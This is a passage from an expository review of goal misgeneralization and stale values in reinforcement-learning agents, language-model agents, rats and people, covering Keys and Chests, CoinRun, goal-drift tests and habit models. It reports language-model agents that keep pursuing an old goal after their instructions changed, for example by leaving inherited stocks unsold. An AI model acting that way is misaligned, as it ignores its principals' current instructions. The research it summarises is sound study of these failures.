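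Laboratory tests may also exaggerate the loss of plasticity. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) notes that most studies switch abruptly from one task to the next, while real surroundings often change gradually. The researchers found that blending one task into the next reduced the loss.

Brown and Young describe their results as consistent with plasticity effects, but their agents could still learn. Performance often dropped when the goal changed and then recovered quickly, so a general inability to learn cannot explain why the old preferences survived. Loss of plasticity would slow the correction of a stale value that the agent keeps encountering, but a value it never encounters again can persist even in a network that learns well.

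### Language models whose goal changes partway through

A language-model agent can keep pursuing an old goal after an instruction has replaced it, even with no change to its weights. The agent acts on its context, the running text of instructions, messages and its own earlier actions. The old goal can persist in that text.

Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, tested goal drift in agents that manage a simulated stock portfolio. Strongly worded instructions nearly eliminated drift in one setting but were not enough when the goal changed partway through. To find out why, the researchers replaced the first phase with one long message that repeated a single token, the unit of text a model processes. The agents then drifted less, so distance from the original instruction alone could not explain the drift. Drift was higher when the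 researchers kept the first phase's user messages and replaced the agent's replies with repeated random sentences. They concluded that the agents were mainly continuing patterns in the earlier text.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used the same simulation with newer models, all from 2025 or earlier. One of their tests comes close to the question of means and ends. They instructed the agent to minimise emissions as an instrumental goal for 16 or 32 steps, and to return to maximising profit once it had passed a specified threshold. The agent had to notice for itself that it had passed the threshold. They then measured the share of its money still in the wrong stocks over the next 10 steps, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

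The newer models consistently detected that the goal had changed, and most had low scores afterwards. The exceptions were Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which seemed to identify the right goal but did not fully act on it.

Models had more trouble dropping the old goal when they took over from an agent that had already failed to drop it. Menon and colleagues had an older model, GPT-4o-mini, work through the emissions phase and 10 further steps before a newer model took over. In the 32-step version, only GPT-5.1 consistently reached a score of 0 within 10 steps. Most of the other models put new money into profitable stocks but did not sell the environmental stocks they had inherited, although the instructions explicitly required them to use the whole budget.

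In another test, the researchers rewrote the original instructions after 15 steps, changing the goal from profit to low emissions without announcing it. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, while the version of Claude that reasons before it answers usually switched.

While this behaviour lasts, the agent acts as if low emissions were a terminal value, but it needn't have stored a value for low emissions. It may be imitating its earlier replies, or it may have missed an unannounced edit. Part of what persists is also outside the model, because the unsold stocks remain in the simulated portfolio.

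Developers can remove a goal that persists only in context by starting a new conversation with the new instructions. But Brown and Young's maze agents had the old preference in their weights, so they carried it into every new maze, and only further training could remove it.

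## How stored value spreads to new situations in neural networks

A table of values covers only the states written into it, so most modern agents compute values with a parameterised function, usually a neural network, that outputs a value for any state. This is called function approximation. The same parameters help determine the values of many states, so when training adjusts a parameter to correct one value, it changes others too. This sharing lets an agent cope with new levels of a game, but it can also lead the agent to place a high value on a means in situations where that means is useless.

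### One weight for every key

Consider a maze with keys and locked chests. Opening a chest brings a reward of 1 and uses up a key, while picking up a key brings nothing. Suppose the agent estimates the value of its situation from the number of keys it holds, using a single weight w:

V = w × keys

The TD update works as it does for a table, except that the correction goes to the weight, in proportion to the number of keys:

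w ← w + α × (target − V) × keys

To keep the arithmetic simple, let each key that will open a chest be worth 0.9, however long the agent waits for the chest. The weight starts at 0 and the learning rate α is 0.5. After one update with one key held and a target of 0.9, the weight rises to 0.45. The agent now values one key at 0.45 and ten keys at 4.5, although it has never held more than one. In levels with plenty of chests, further training brings the weight to 0.9, which is correct there because every key opens a chest.

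The agent then enters a level with ten keys and three chests.

| Keys held | Stored value | True value with plenty of chests | True value with three chests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 2.7 |

The agent values ten keys at 9.0, although it can use only three of them. It will also tend to collect keys before opening chests. Picking up a key appears to gain 0.9, while opening a chest gains 0.1, because it uses up a key valued at 0.9 for a reward of 1. If a key and a chest are equally close, the agent goes for the key.

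The 9.0 was never right for this level, so it is not a stale value. The correct rule is 0.9 times the number of keys or remaining chests, whichever is smaller. When chests outnumber keys, this rule and the agent's rule give the same values, so training on such levels cannot favour one over the other.

Corrections spread in the same way. If the agent holds ten keys in the new level and learns that they are worth 2.7, the error is −6.3. Even with a learning rate of 0.01, the weight drops from 0.9 to 0.27, and the agent then values three keys in a level full of chests at 0.81, although they are worth 2.7. A single weight cannot fit both kinds of level, so the agent also needs to take the number of chests into account.

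### The Keys and Chests experiment

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to demonstrate goal misgeneralization in trained agents. An agent with this failure keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue something other than the reward it received in training.

One of their environments, Keys and Chests, is a video-game maze with the same rules as the example above. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them and the detours delayed its reward. The game displays collected keys in the top right corner of the screen, and occasionally the agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the displayed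 keys.

Langosco and colleagues describe the agent as having learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that this goal was easier to learn than opening chests because the agent made progress on it more often, and the two goals coincided during training.

An agent that valued every key at 0.9 would behave much like this. But the evidence from Keys and Chests is behavioural. It shows that key-collecting spread to levels where it didn't help, but doesn't show whether a stored value for keys caused this.

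### When the actor and the critic disagree

The same researchers did examine stored values in another game, CoinRun. Their agents had an actor that chose actions and a critic that estimated values. Training made the actor more likely to choose an action if it turned out better than the critic's estimate. After training, the agents used only the actor to choose actions. The actor and critic shared all but the final layers of a neural network.

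In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin that gives a reward of 10. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. In tests with the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

A test of what the critic valued compared its estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

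Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. An actor that pursued what the critic valued would have stopped at the wall, or come back to it after passing through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and went through. In a typical run, the critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, so the actor was leaving the place the critic rated best. They call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

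A policy therefore need not pursue what the value function stores. In training, moving right had always led to the wall and the coin, so the critic's feedback was consistent with a simple tendency to move right, which the actor learned. Someone who inspected only the critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall. Correcting the critic might not have helped, because an actor can learn the wrong goal even from a critic that has learned the true values. The example with one weight applies directly only to agents that choose actions by comparing values. In an actor-critic agent, stored value affects behaviour through a second learned function, which can have errors of its own.

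The end wall also differs from a key because it was only next to the coin and was never a means to anything. CoinRun is good evidence that a critic can value the wrong thing and that an actor can ignore the critic, but weaker evidence about means becoming ends.

### How far value spreads under TD learning

Interference measures how updating one state's value affects the values of other states. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (Bengio, Pineau and Precup, 2020) uses one version of this measure, which multiplies the gradients of two states' values entry by entry and adds up the results. A state's gradient lists how strongly each parameter affects that state's value. In a table, different states share no parameters, so the interference between them is 0. In the one-weight example, the gradient is the number of keys, so the interference between holding one key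 and holding ten is 1 × 10 = 10.

Neural networks could in principle be anywhere between these extremes. Bengio and colleagues found that TD learning makes them behave more like the table. On three Atari games, they measured how an update for one state affected the errors for states up to 30 steps earlier or later. When a network learned from the fixed outputs of an already trained agent, the update also improved the values of nearby states, especially those within 10 steps. With Q-learning, a TD method, this effect was more than ten times smaller and faded faster with distance.

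The researchers suspect that bootstrapping is the cause, because it makes the targets for neighbouring states inconsistent. Suppose there are no rewards and no discounting, and six successive states have the values 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2. The first state's value should go up, the second's should go down, and so on. An update that spreads to all of them will improve half of the values and worsen the rest, so the network does better if it treats neighbours separately. In line with this, the gradients of neighbouring states became more similar when they used a TD method that relies less on bootstrapping.

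*Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) offers a related explanation based on the order in which TD learning acquires values. Early estimates have sharp jumps that the final values lack. In our corridor, for example, the values after the first trip were 0, 0 and 5, while the true values rise gently from 8.1 to 10. A network that has to fit such jumps early learns to tell neighbouring states apart and then generalises less between them.

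Lyle and colleagues measured this spread by counting roughly how many independent patterns of change a network's updates could produce, a number they call the update rank. A table has one pattern for each state, while a function with one parameter has only one pattern in total. On Atari games with frequent rewards, value networks were more table-like after training than when their parameters were random. Networks trained without reward did not become more table-like.

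They also compared actors with critics on a collection of games called Procgen. Early in training, a critic with its own network had a markedly higher update rank than the actors in every game, including Heist, which Langosco and colleagues adapted to make Keys and Chests. In some games, the actors' update rank later rose above the critic's. An actor's tendencies may therefore spread to new situations more readily than a critic's values do, at least at first.

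A critic's values can still spread beyond the situations where the agent learned them. The critic in CoinRun gave high values to the ends of levels that weren't in its training. One likely reason for the difference is the amount of variety in training. Lyle and colleagues' Procgen agents trained on 10 levels of each game, while Langosco and colleagues normally used 100,000. Langosco and colleagues argue that agents with too little variety memorise sequences of actions and fail altogether in new surroundings. With more variety, agents learn skills that carry over to new levels, and a mistaken goal can carry over too.

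### Training on levels that separate means from ends

The agent trained on 100,000 CoinRun levels that all had the coin at the end, so it didn't learn to value the coin. With the coin placed randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent was much less likely to run past it in the test.

A second experiment involving a real means to reward had a similar outcome. In the Monster Gridworld that Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe in *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent gains 1 for each apple and loses 1 whenever a monster hits it. Picking up a shield brings no reward, but a shield destroys the next monster that attacks. Some agents trained only on 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, these agents kept collecting shields after they had destroyed all the monsters, and they collected fewer apples as a result. Agents trained on 100-step episodes,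 which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 steps. Once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields only about as often as an agent moving at random.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied how common such informative levels need to be. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can perfectly pursue a proxy goal, such as collecting keys, and still do badly at the true goal.

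Standard training maximises the average reward over all training levels. The researchers prove that if distinguishing levels are rare enough, a policy can pursue the proxy everywhere and still count as nearly optimal. Suppose scores on each level range from 0 to 1, and training stops once the average is within 0.02 of the best possible. If 1% of the levels are distinguishing, a policy that scores 0 on those levels and performs optimally on the rest loses at most 0.01 on average, so training may stop there. That policy will do badly after release if most of the levels it encounters are distinguishing. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but whether it happens depends on which policies the algorithm learns most easily.

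The researchers propose minimising the worst-case regret instead. An agent's regret on a level is the best possible score minus the agent's own. An adversary, another part of the training program, selects the levels with the highest regret for the agent to train on. An agent that wastes time on useless keys will then face more and more levels with too many keys. The researchers prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within some margin of the minimum, its average score is within the same margin of the best possible on any mix of levels available to the adversary. This guarantee assumes that the adversary can find the worst levels, that the reward is correct in them, and that the agent can see everything relevant about its level.

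To test the idea, they built their own version of Keys and Chests in a 13 × 13 grid. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. Each chest is worth 1 and keys are worth nothing. An episode ends after 128 steps, or earlier if the agent has opened three chests, the most that either kind of level allows. An agent carrying more than three keys has collected too many, so the researchers recorded the average number of keys that agents carried. The agents could see all the remaining keys and chests, so they had the information needed to stop collecting keys.

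With standard training, agents collected too many keys unless distinguishing levels made up at least about 10% of the training levels. The threshold was also about 10% in a maze where cheese usually lay in one corner, but only about 1% in a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish.

Regret-based training could do far better, but it requires the best possible score for each level. In this small game, a program can calculate that score by checking all 21,600 routes that collect three keys and open three of the ten chests, with a key always available when the agent needs one. With exact scores, the most advanced regret-based method prevented the problem at every share of distinguishing levels the researchers tried above zero, down to 0.001%.

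For most realistic tasks nobody can calculate the best possible score, so the practical version of the method substitutes the highest score the agent has achieved on the level. In Keys and Chests, this substitution made the most advanced method perform worse than standard training. Suppose the best possible score on a level is 2.5, but the agent has always spent too much time collecting keys to score more than 1. Its estimated regret is then close to 0, although its true regret is at least 1.5, so the adversary is unlikely to select the level. Overvaluing keys can therefore keep the agent from training on the levels that would correct the mistake.

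### Whether the problem is limited to simple agents

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, which mainly disputes the argument that AI systems will seek power to a catastrophic degree, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) objects that many examples of goal misgeneralization depend on very simple systems. Thorstad grants that a simple agent in a game that rewards opening chests may come to collect keys for their own sake, but considers this much less likely for a language model trained on text about nearly every area of human knowledge. According to Thorstad, any current language model can explain why it would be a mistake to collect keys and ignore chests. When Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o about this, it rejected the idea because the game rewards opened chests, and called hoarding keys "counterproductive".

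Thorstad also argues that misgeneralization becomes less likely as systems train on a broader range of environments. The results above support this if the additional environments separate the means from the end.

The argument about explanation is weaker. GPT-4o answered a question about the game but didn't play it, and stating a reason is a different ability from acting on it. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) compared the two abilities in Google's Gemma 2 models, which repeatedly chose between buttons with unknown payouts, a task that rewards trying enough buttons to find the best one. The models' written reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but even when it was correct, 64% of their actions were greedy, meaning they chose the best-paying button they had tried so far. Further training with reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between reasoning and action.

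*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, the same language model that Arghal and colleagues had tested with useless keys. Its task was to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In three illustrative failures, the model correctly identified a direction as blocked and then tried to move that way, although the answer and the move came from separate queries.

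They also estimated how much value the model lost by not taking the best action given its apparent beliefs about its location and what it was carrying. Over 3,194 decisions, the average loss was 0.467 when the model had to act immediately and 0.268 when it reasoned first. The loss was about as large when the model's internal activity correctly encoded its situation, so mistaken beliefs don't explain it. However, the size of the loss is uncertain because they inferred the model's values from its own choices, and when the model reasoned first, those inferred values predicted only 45.2% of its actions in new states.

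The model's written reasoning also didn't reliably show when it made its choice. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced the model to choose an action. Its preferred action typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions the text explicitly announced a choice, and in nearly all of them the model had already settled on its action, typically about 500 tokens before the announcement.

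Language models can also carry a means over to cases where it is useless. Shah and colleagues told Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, to evaluate expressions and give the answer once it knew all the values. The prompt included ten worked examples, each with two unknowns whose values the model had to ask for before it could evaluate the expression. When they then asked Gopher to evaluate 6 + 2, it first asked, "What's 6?"

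Arghal and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about keys. When GPT-OSS-20B needed a key, 98.6% of its moves on the way to it were optimal, so it could clearly use a key as a means. It still picked up a useless key in 17% of runs, but this was far less often than in Keys and Chests, where hoarding was routine. The difference supports Thorstad's view that language models are less prone to this mistake, though the two tasks differ in many other ways. All the language models in these experiments are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and the gap between a model's knowledge and its actions may be smaller in those.

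## When it pays to trust a stored value instead of planning again

An agent that planned afresh before every action would rarely act on a stale value, as long as its model of the world was up to date. But the computation needed for planning grows steeply with the number of steps the agent looks ahead. If it has b actions to choose from at each step (the branching factor) and looks d steps ahead, there are bᵈ possible sequences. With a stored value for each action, it only has to look up and compare b numbers, however distant the reward is, and with a stored policy it needs only one lookup.

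| Actions per step | Sequences over 2 steps | Over 5 steps | Over 10 steps | Stored values to compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 32 | 1,024 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 1,024 | about 1 million | 4 |
| 35 (a typical chess position) | 1,225 | about 53 million | about 2.8 million billion | 35 |

Planning takes less computation when many sequences lead to the same situation. In the number game, for example, a table of about a thousand entries replaces a million sequences. But this table is a cache, and it helps with later moves only if the planner keeps it.

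Planners can also stop searching early and use stored values in place of further search, as AlphaGo does. The simulated planner in Keramati and colleagues' model of animal habits looks at most three steps ahead before it relies on stored values. An agent that plans this way can still act on a stale value if that value lies just beyond the end of its search.

Keramati and colleagues note that planning uses working memory and energy as well as time, and that it is difficult to deliberate about more than one thing at once. A taxi driver, for example, can carry out many driving habits at the same time while thinking about a single question, such as the shortest route. Keramati and colleagues place their model in the tradition of bounded rationality, which holds that a decision method is good only if its results justify the effort it takes. That tradition goes back to Herbert Simon's argument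 that agents have limited computing power and must act within a reasonable time.

### Letting the more certain system decide

An agent that can both plan and look up stored values needs an arbitration rule, which determines which of the two it uses. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that the more certain system should decide. In their model, a planner and a TD learner each estimate the chance that an action will eventually lead to food, and each tracks the uncertainty of its estimate as a variance. The agent uses the estimate with the smaller variance as the action's value.

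The planner's value estimates are more certain early in training because it can apply each new observation to every decision at once, whereas TD learning updates the values of earlier decisions only gradually. But a realistic tree of possibilities is too large to search completely. Daw and colleagues represent the resulting mistakes as noise that builds up with each step of the search. Looking up a stored value adds no such noise, so after long training it can be more accurate than planning and require less computation.

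Suppose a well-trained stored value has a variance of 0.03. The planner has a variance of 0.01 before it searches, and each step adds 0.015. One step from the food, the planner's variance is 0.025, so the agent uses the planner. Two steps away, the planner's variance is 0.04, so the agent uses the stored value instead.

Experiments with rats show a similar pattern. The rats learned to press a lever and then enter a food tray. Experimenters then made the food unappealing, for instance by pairing it with illness, and tested the rats without delivering any. Moderately trained rats pressed the lever less, but extensively trained rats kept pressing. Even extensively trained rats entered the tray less, a step closer to the food than pressing the lever, though Daw and colleagues consider this evidence weaker. Lever pressing also stayed sensitive to the food's value when rats had two actions that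 led to two different foods. In the model, this happens because the same amount of experience is spread over more actions, which leaves each stored value less certain.

Daw and colleagues' rule doesn't save any computation, because the planner has to work out its estimate and variance for every decision, even when the agent ends up using the stored value. Keramati and colleagues object that this is hard to reconcile with the effects of practice, which makes responses faster and shifts brain activity away from areas associated with planning.

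### Planning only when the information is worth its cost

Keramati and colleagues' own rule has the agent decide whether to plan before it does any planning. For each action, the agent plans only if

value of perfect information > average reward per second × seconds of deliberation

The right-hand side is the reward the agent could have earned in the time it spends planning. If it usually earns 0.5 units of reward per second and planning takes 0.2 seconds, it gives up 0.1 units by planning.

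The left-hand side is the average improvement the agent can expect from learning an action's exact value. This information helps only if it changes the agent's choice. Suppose an agent has stored a value of 10 for one action and 8 for another. It is certain about the 8, but the 10 is the mean of a bell-shaped distribution with standard deviation σ (sigma). If the better action's true value is 9 or 12, the agent would have chosen it anyway and gains nothing from planning. If the true value is 7, planning lets the agent switch to the other action and gain 1. Averaging over all possible true values gives

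value of information = σ [ φ(d) − d Φ(−d) ], with d = (10 − 8) / σ

Here d is the gap between the two actions in standard deviations, φ(d) is the height of the standard bell curve at d, and Φ(−d) is the probability that the better action's true value is below 8.

| Standard deviation of the 10 | Chance that its true value is below 8 | Average gain from switching in those cases | Value of information | Decision if planning costs 0.1 |
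|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 1.05 | 0.167 | Plan |
| 1.5 | 9% | 0.70 | 0.064 | Look up |
| 0.5 | 0.003% | 0.11 | 0.000004 | Look up |

The agent should plan when the standard deviation is 2, because the information is worth more than the 0.1 the agent gives up to get it. The information is worth almost nothing when the standard deviation is 0.5.

The decision also depends on how close the alternatives are. If both actions had a stored value of 10, and one had a standard deviation of 0.5, the information from planning would be worth about 0.2 and the agent would plan. The model therefore predicts that extensively trained rats will keep planning when they can choose between two equally attractive foods. An agent that usually earns more reward also forgoes more while it plans. If the average reward doubled to 1 per second, the agent would forgo 0.2 units of reward by planning, and it would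 rely on the stored value even with a standard deviation of 2.

Keramati and colleagues tested the rule in a simulation of the lever experiment, in which food was worth 1 until pairing it with poison lowered its worth to −1. When this happened after 40 training trials, the agent was still planning and immediately lost its preference for the lever. When it happened after 240 trials, the agent kept its preference for a while, because it had stopped planning after about 100 trials, when its stored values for pressing the lever and for the alternative had become clearly different.

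The rule also fits the way rats hesitate at junctions in a maze, looking one way and then the other before they choose. They do this less with practice. Dolan and Dayan note that rats that hesitate more also tend to be better learners.

### A confident value that is wrong

Keramati and colleagues' rule calculates the benefit of planning only from the stored values and their uncertainty, not from what the planner knows. Suppose an agent has stored a value of 10 for an action, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and then learns from someone that the action is now worth 0. Planning would gain the agent 8, because it would switch to the other action. But the stored distribution hasn't changed, so the rule still puts the value of the information at 0.000004, and the agent uses the stored 10 and takes the worthless action.

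Keramati and colleagues acknowledge this problem for verbal instructions, which can improve the planner's knowledge without affecting the calculation. The same thing happens in their simulation. The extensively trained agent kept pressing the lever, even though its planner already had a value of −1 for the food, because it wasn't using the planner.

The standard deviation reflects how much relevant experience the agent has had and how consistent it was. It can't reflect a change the agent hasn't yet encountered through its own actions. A long run of consistent rewards therefore makes a stored value more reliable in a stable world, but also makes the agent less likely to check it after a sudden change.

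The simulated agent eventually returned to planning. Because the test delivered no food, its average reward fell towards 0, so it gave up less reward by taking time to deliberate. The stored values of the two actions also moved closer together, which made the information from planning more valuable. But this correction depends on the agent detecting that rewards have stopped. If it earned plenty of reward elsewhere, its average would stay high, and it would still give up a lot of reward by taking time to plan.

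Daw and colleagues' rule has a related weakness, because it compares the two variances and ignores how far apart the estimates are. Suppose the planner estimates the lever's value at 0 with a variance of 0.04, and the stored value is 1 with a variance of 0.03. The rule selects the stored value, although such a large disagreement suggests that something has changed. An agent could treat disagreement as a warning, but it could detect the disagreement only by sometimes planning even when its stored values seemed reliable.

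The two rules also differ on whether uncertainty in the planner affects the choice between systems. In *Neurocomputational model of compulsivity*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared 30 patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder with 30 healthy people. They found that the patients relied more on stored values, and they attributed this to a more uncertain planning system. This fits Daw and colleagues' account, but it doesn't test the two rules against each other, because the model they fitted to the choices already assumed that the less uncertain system takes control.

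### Whether people plan when it pays

Both rules assume that planning sometimes earns more reward than relying on stored values. In the two-step task, the standard laboratory test of planning in people, planning turned out to earn no more reward. In one version of the task, participants choose between two spaceships. Each flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30% of the time. On arrival, participants choose between two aliens, whose chances of handing over treasure drift slowly between 25% and 75%.

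Suppose a spaceship flies to the planet it rarely visits, and the participant finds treasure there. Someone who relies on stored values tends to choose the same spaceship again because it led to a reward. A planner tends to choose the other spaceship, which usually flies to the planet with the treasure. Researchers use many such choices to estimate a planning weight between 0 (stored values only) and 1 (planning only).

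In *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016), Kool, Cushman and Gershman simulated this task with a wide range of learning rates and other settings, and found that planning never earned noticeably more than relying on stored values. The aliens' chances of giving a reward were too similar for the choice of planet to matter much, and those chances changed slowly enough for stored values to keep up. A good plan also often led to the wrong planet because of the rare trips.

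The researchers then designed a version in which planning does earn more points than relying on stored values. Each trial starts with one of two pairs of spaceships, chosen at random. In each pair, one spaceship always flies to the red planet and the other always flies to the purple one. Each planet has a single alien, whose reward drifts more quickly, between −4 and 5 points. A participant who finds a good reward on the red planet can use that information with either pair by planning. A participant relying on stored values would apply it only to the pair they had just used.

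Kool and colleagues analysed data from 381 people, who each did one of the two versions. People who planned more did not earn significantly more in the original version (a correlation of 0.10), but they did in the new one (0.55). The fitted relationship for the new version implied that someone who only planned would earn more than twice as many points as someone who only used stored values. People also planned more in the new version, with a median planning weight of 0.48 compared with 0.27.

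This suggests that people plan more when planning is worthwhile. But the two versions differed in several ways, and Kool and colleagues note that either the predictable flights or the possibility of losing points might itself have encouraged planning.

A follow-up from the same group, *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* (2017), estimated separate planning weights for low-stakes and high-stakes trials. Larger rewards led people to plan more, but only in the task where planning was likely to earn more than relying on stored values. Keramati and colleagues' rule would predict this. If all rewards on a single trial are five times as large, the value of information in the middle row of the table rises from 0.064 to 0.32. The reward given up by taking time to plan stays close to 0.1, because it depends on the average reward over many trials. If planning cannot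 improve the choice, its benefit stays at zero however large the rewards are.

People also plan less when planning takes more effort. In *Planning Complexity Registers as a Cost in Metacontrol*, Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2018) tested 98 people and compared trials that required one choice, among three spaceships, with trials that required two choices in a row. The average planning weight for the first choice was 0.70 on the shorter trials and 0.50 on the longer ones.

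To test whether people simply couldn't plan that far ahead, the researchers repeated the experiment with more training and 10 seconds for each choice instead of 2. They also included trials in which they told participants that one planet had a large reward, to check whether participants could find their way there. Even those who made no mistakes on these trials planned less on the longer ordinary trials. They seem to have been able to plan but less willing to do so, as a cost-benefit account predicts.

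Some evidence suggests that people can plan more on harder problems. Kim, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration*, had also expected people to plan less. They had 24 people make two choices per trial to collect coloured tokens, whose cash value changed from trial to trial. On some trials the second choice had four options instead of two. People planned more with four options, unless the results of their choices were also highly unpredictable, in which case they relied more on stored values.

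One possible explanation is that the two experiments made planning harder in different ways. Kool and colleagues added a step to the plan, which makes planning require more computation. Kim, Park and colleagues added options, which also makes stored values less reliable because people have less experience of each option. In Daw and colleagues' model, spreading experience over more actions favours planning for the same reason. However, Kim, Park and colleagues' result comes from a small group, and they inferred how much people planned partly by comparing 117 versions of a model.

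### Plans that people leave alone

The philosopher Michael Bratman made a related argument about human intentions in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). Because people have limited time to deliberate and need to coordinate with others and with their own later actions, they settle some questions in advance and normally treat them as closed. Someone who has decided to take the train to a meeting doesn't reconsider driving every time they see their car. They then decide which train to catch and tell a colleague when they will arrive. These further plans would be of little use if the person kept reopening the first decision.

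For Bratman, whether it is rational to stick to a plan depends on how well a person's general habits of reconsidering serve them in the long run. Sticking to a plan can therefore be rational even when reconsidering it would have revealed something better. In the middle row of the table, for example, the agent chooses the worse action 9% of the time and loses an average of 0.064 per decision. It could avoid these mistakes by checking every time, but it would then lose 0.1 per decision.

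People usually remember what a plan is for, which gives plans an advantage over stored values. If the meeting is cancelled, the traveller can see at once that there is no reason to catch the train. The stored 9 at the key in our corridor doesn't include what the key is for. Bratman's argument therefore supports leaving stored values alone only if the agent has another way to tell when they need checking.

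Bratman also denies that making a plan gives someone a new reason of the ordinary kind to carry it out. If it did, people could make a foolish action sensible just by deciding to do it. An intention can make it reasonable not to reconsider a decision without making the intended action more valuable in itself.

### Why this does not justify new ends

These arguments show that a limited agent can be right to act on stored values and accept some mistakes, but not that it should start to value the means as ends. In Daw and colleagues' account, the two systems are "pursuing identical rational ends" and differ only in how they estimate which action will achieve them. Under Keramati and colleagues' rule, planning is valuable because a stored value may be wrong about future reward. If an agent valued a key as an end, discovering that the key no longer led to a prize would not show that this value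 was mistaken.

The difference matters even when planning isn't worthwhile and the agent would pursue the key either way, because planning can become worthwhile later. If a faster processor halves the reward lost to planning from 0.1 to 0.05, the agent in the middle row of the table should begin to plan, because the information is worth 0.064. It may then find that the key is useless and stop fetching it. An agent that wanted the key for its own sake would use the extra computing power to find better ways of getting it.

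Some researchers argue that limited agents can benefit from extra rewards for useful intermediate steps, but these rewards change what the agent is trying to achieve and need their own justification.

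## Habits that store an action and no value

Daw and colleagues explain that the overtrained rats keep pressing the lever because pressing has a high stored value. The editorial *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* calls this the model-free account of habit.

On a rival account, a habit contains no value. *Habits without values* (Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, 2019) models a habit as a tendency to repeat whatever the agent has recently done in the same situation. Reward matters only indirectly, by affecting which actions the agent takes often enough to become habits. This is close to how psychologists traditionally understood habits. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) review evidence that cues such as a place, a time of day or the previous action in a sequence can trigger a habit without activating a goal.

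### Two update rules

Suppose that pressing a lever brings food immediately, so there is no later state to consider. The two accounts then use these rules:

Stored value: Q ← Q + α [ reward − Q ]

Habit strength: H ← H + α [ action − H ]

Q is the stored value of pressing, and the first bracket is the reward prediction error. H is the strength of the habit of pressing, between 0 and 1. "Action" is 1 if the agent presses and 0 otherwise, so the second bracket is the action taken minus the action expected, called the action prediction error. *Dopamine role in learning and action inference* (Bogacz, 2020) combines rules of this form in a model with a goal-directed system, which learns about rewards, and a habit system, which learns only about actions.

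In the following example, the first three presses bring food worth 10 and the next three bring nothing. Both learning rates are 0.5.

| Press | Reward | Reward prediction error | Stored value | Action prediction error | Habit strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 10 | 2.5 | 8.75 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0 | −8.75 | 4.38 | 0.13 | 0.94 |
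| 5 | 0 | −4.38 | 2.19 | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 0 | −2.19 | 1.09 | 0.03 | 0.98 |

Each unrewarded press lowers the stored value but makes the habit slightly stronger. The habit weakens only when the agent does something else in the same situation, so another system has to produce that other action.

The chapter *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, by Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, illustrates this with a simulated choice between two actions. Action A produced a reward half the time and action B never did, until the two swapped after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed system soon learned that B was better, but the habit system kept favouring A until long after the swap, when the agent had begun to choose B more consistently. In a similar simulation by Bogacz, the old habit kept strengthening for about 20 trials after the correct responses changed. The sudden change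 also made the goal-directed system's predictions less certain, which briefly reduced that system's influence when the agent most needed it.

Both accounts can explain why overtrained rats keep pressing at the start of a test without food, so that result favours neither. Other findings favour repetition. Miller and colleagues point out that people and animals tend to repeat earlier choices whatever the outcome, which a habit system of this kind would produce. They also note that brain activity related to stored values overlaps with activity related to planning, mostly in regions that support goal-directed behaviour. They therefore suggest that stored values and planning both belong to the goal-directed system, and that habits are separate from both.

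There is also some evidence from people. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) separately varied how often participants made a response and how much it was worth. More frequent responses became stronger habits, and the strength of these habits had little relation to value-based measures of habit. However, the laboratory measures didn't agree with one another or with participants' reports of their daily habits, so it is unclear how well any of them captures what people ordinarily call a habit.

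### A signal for repetition in mice

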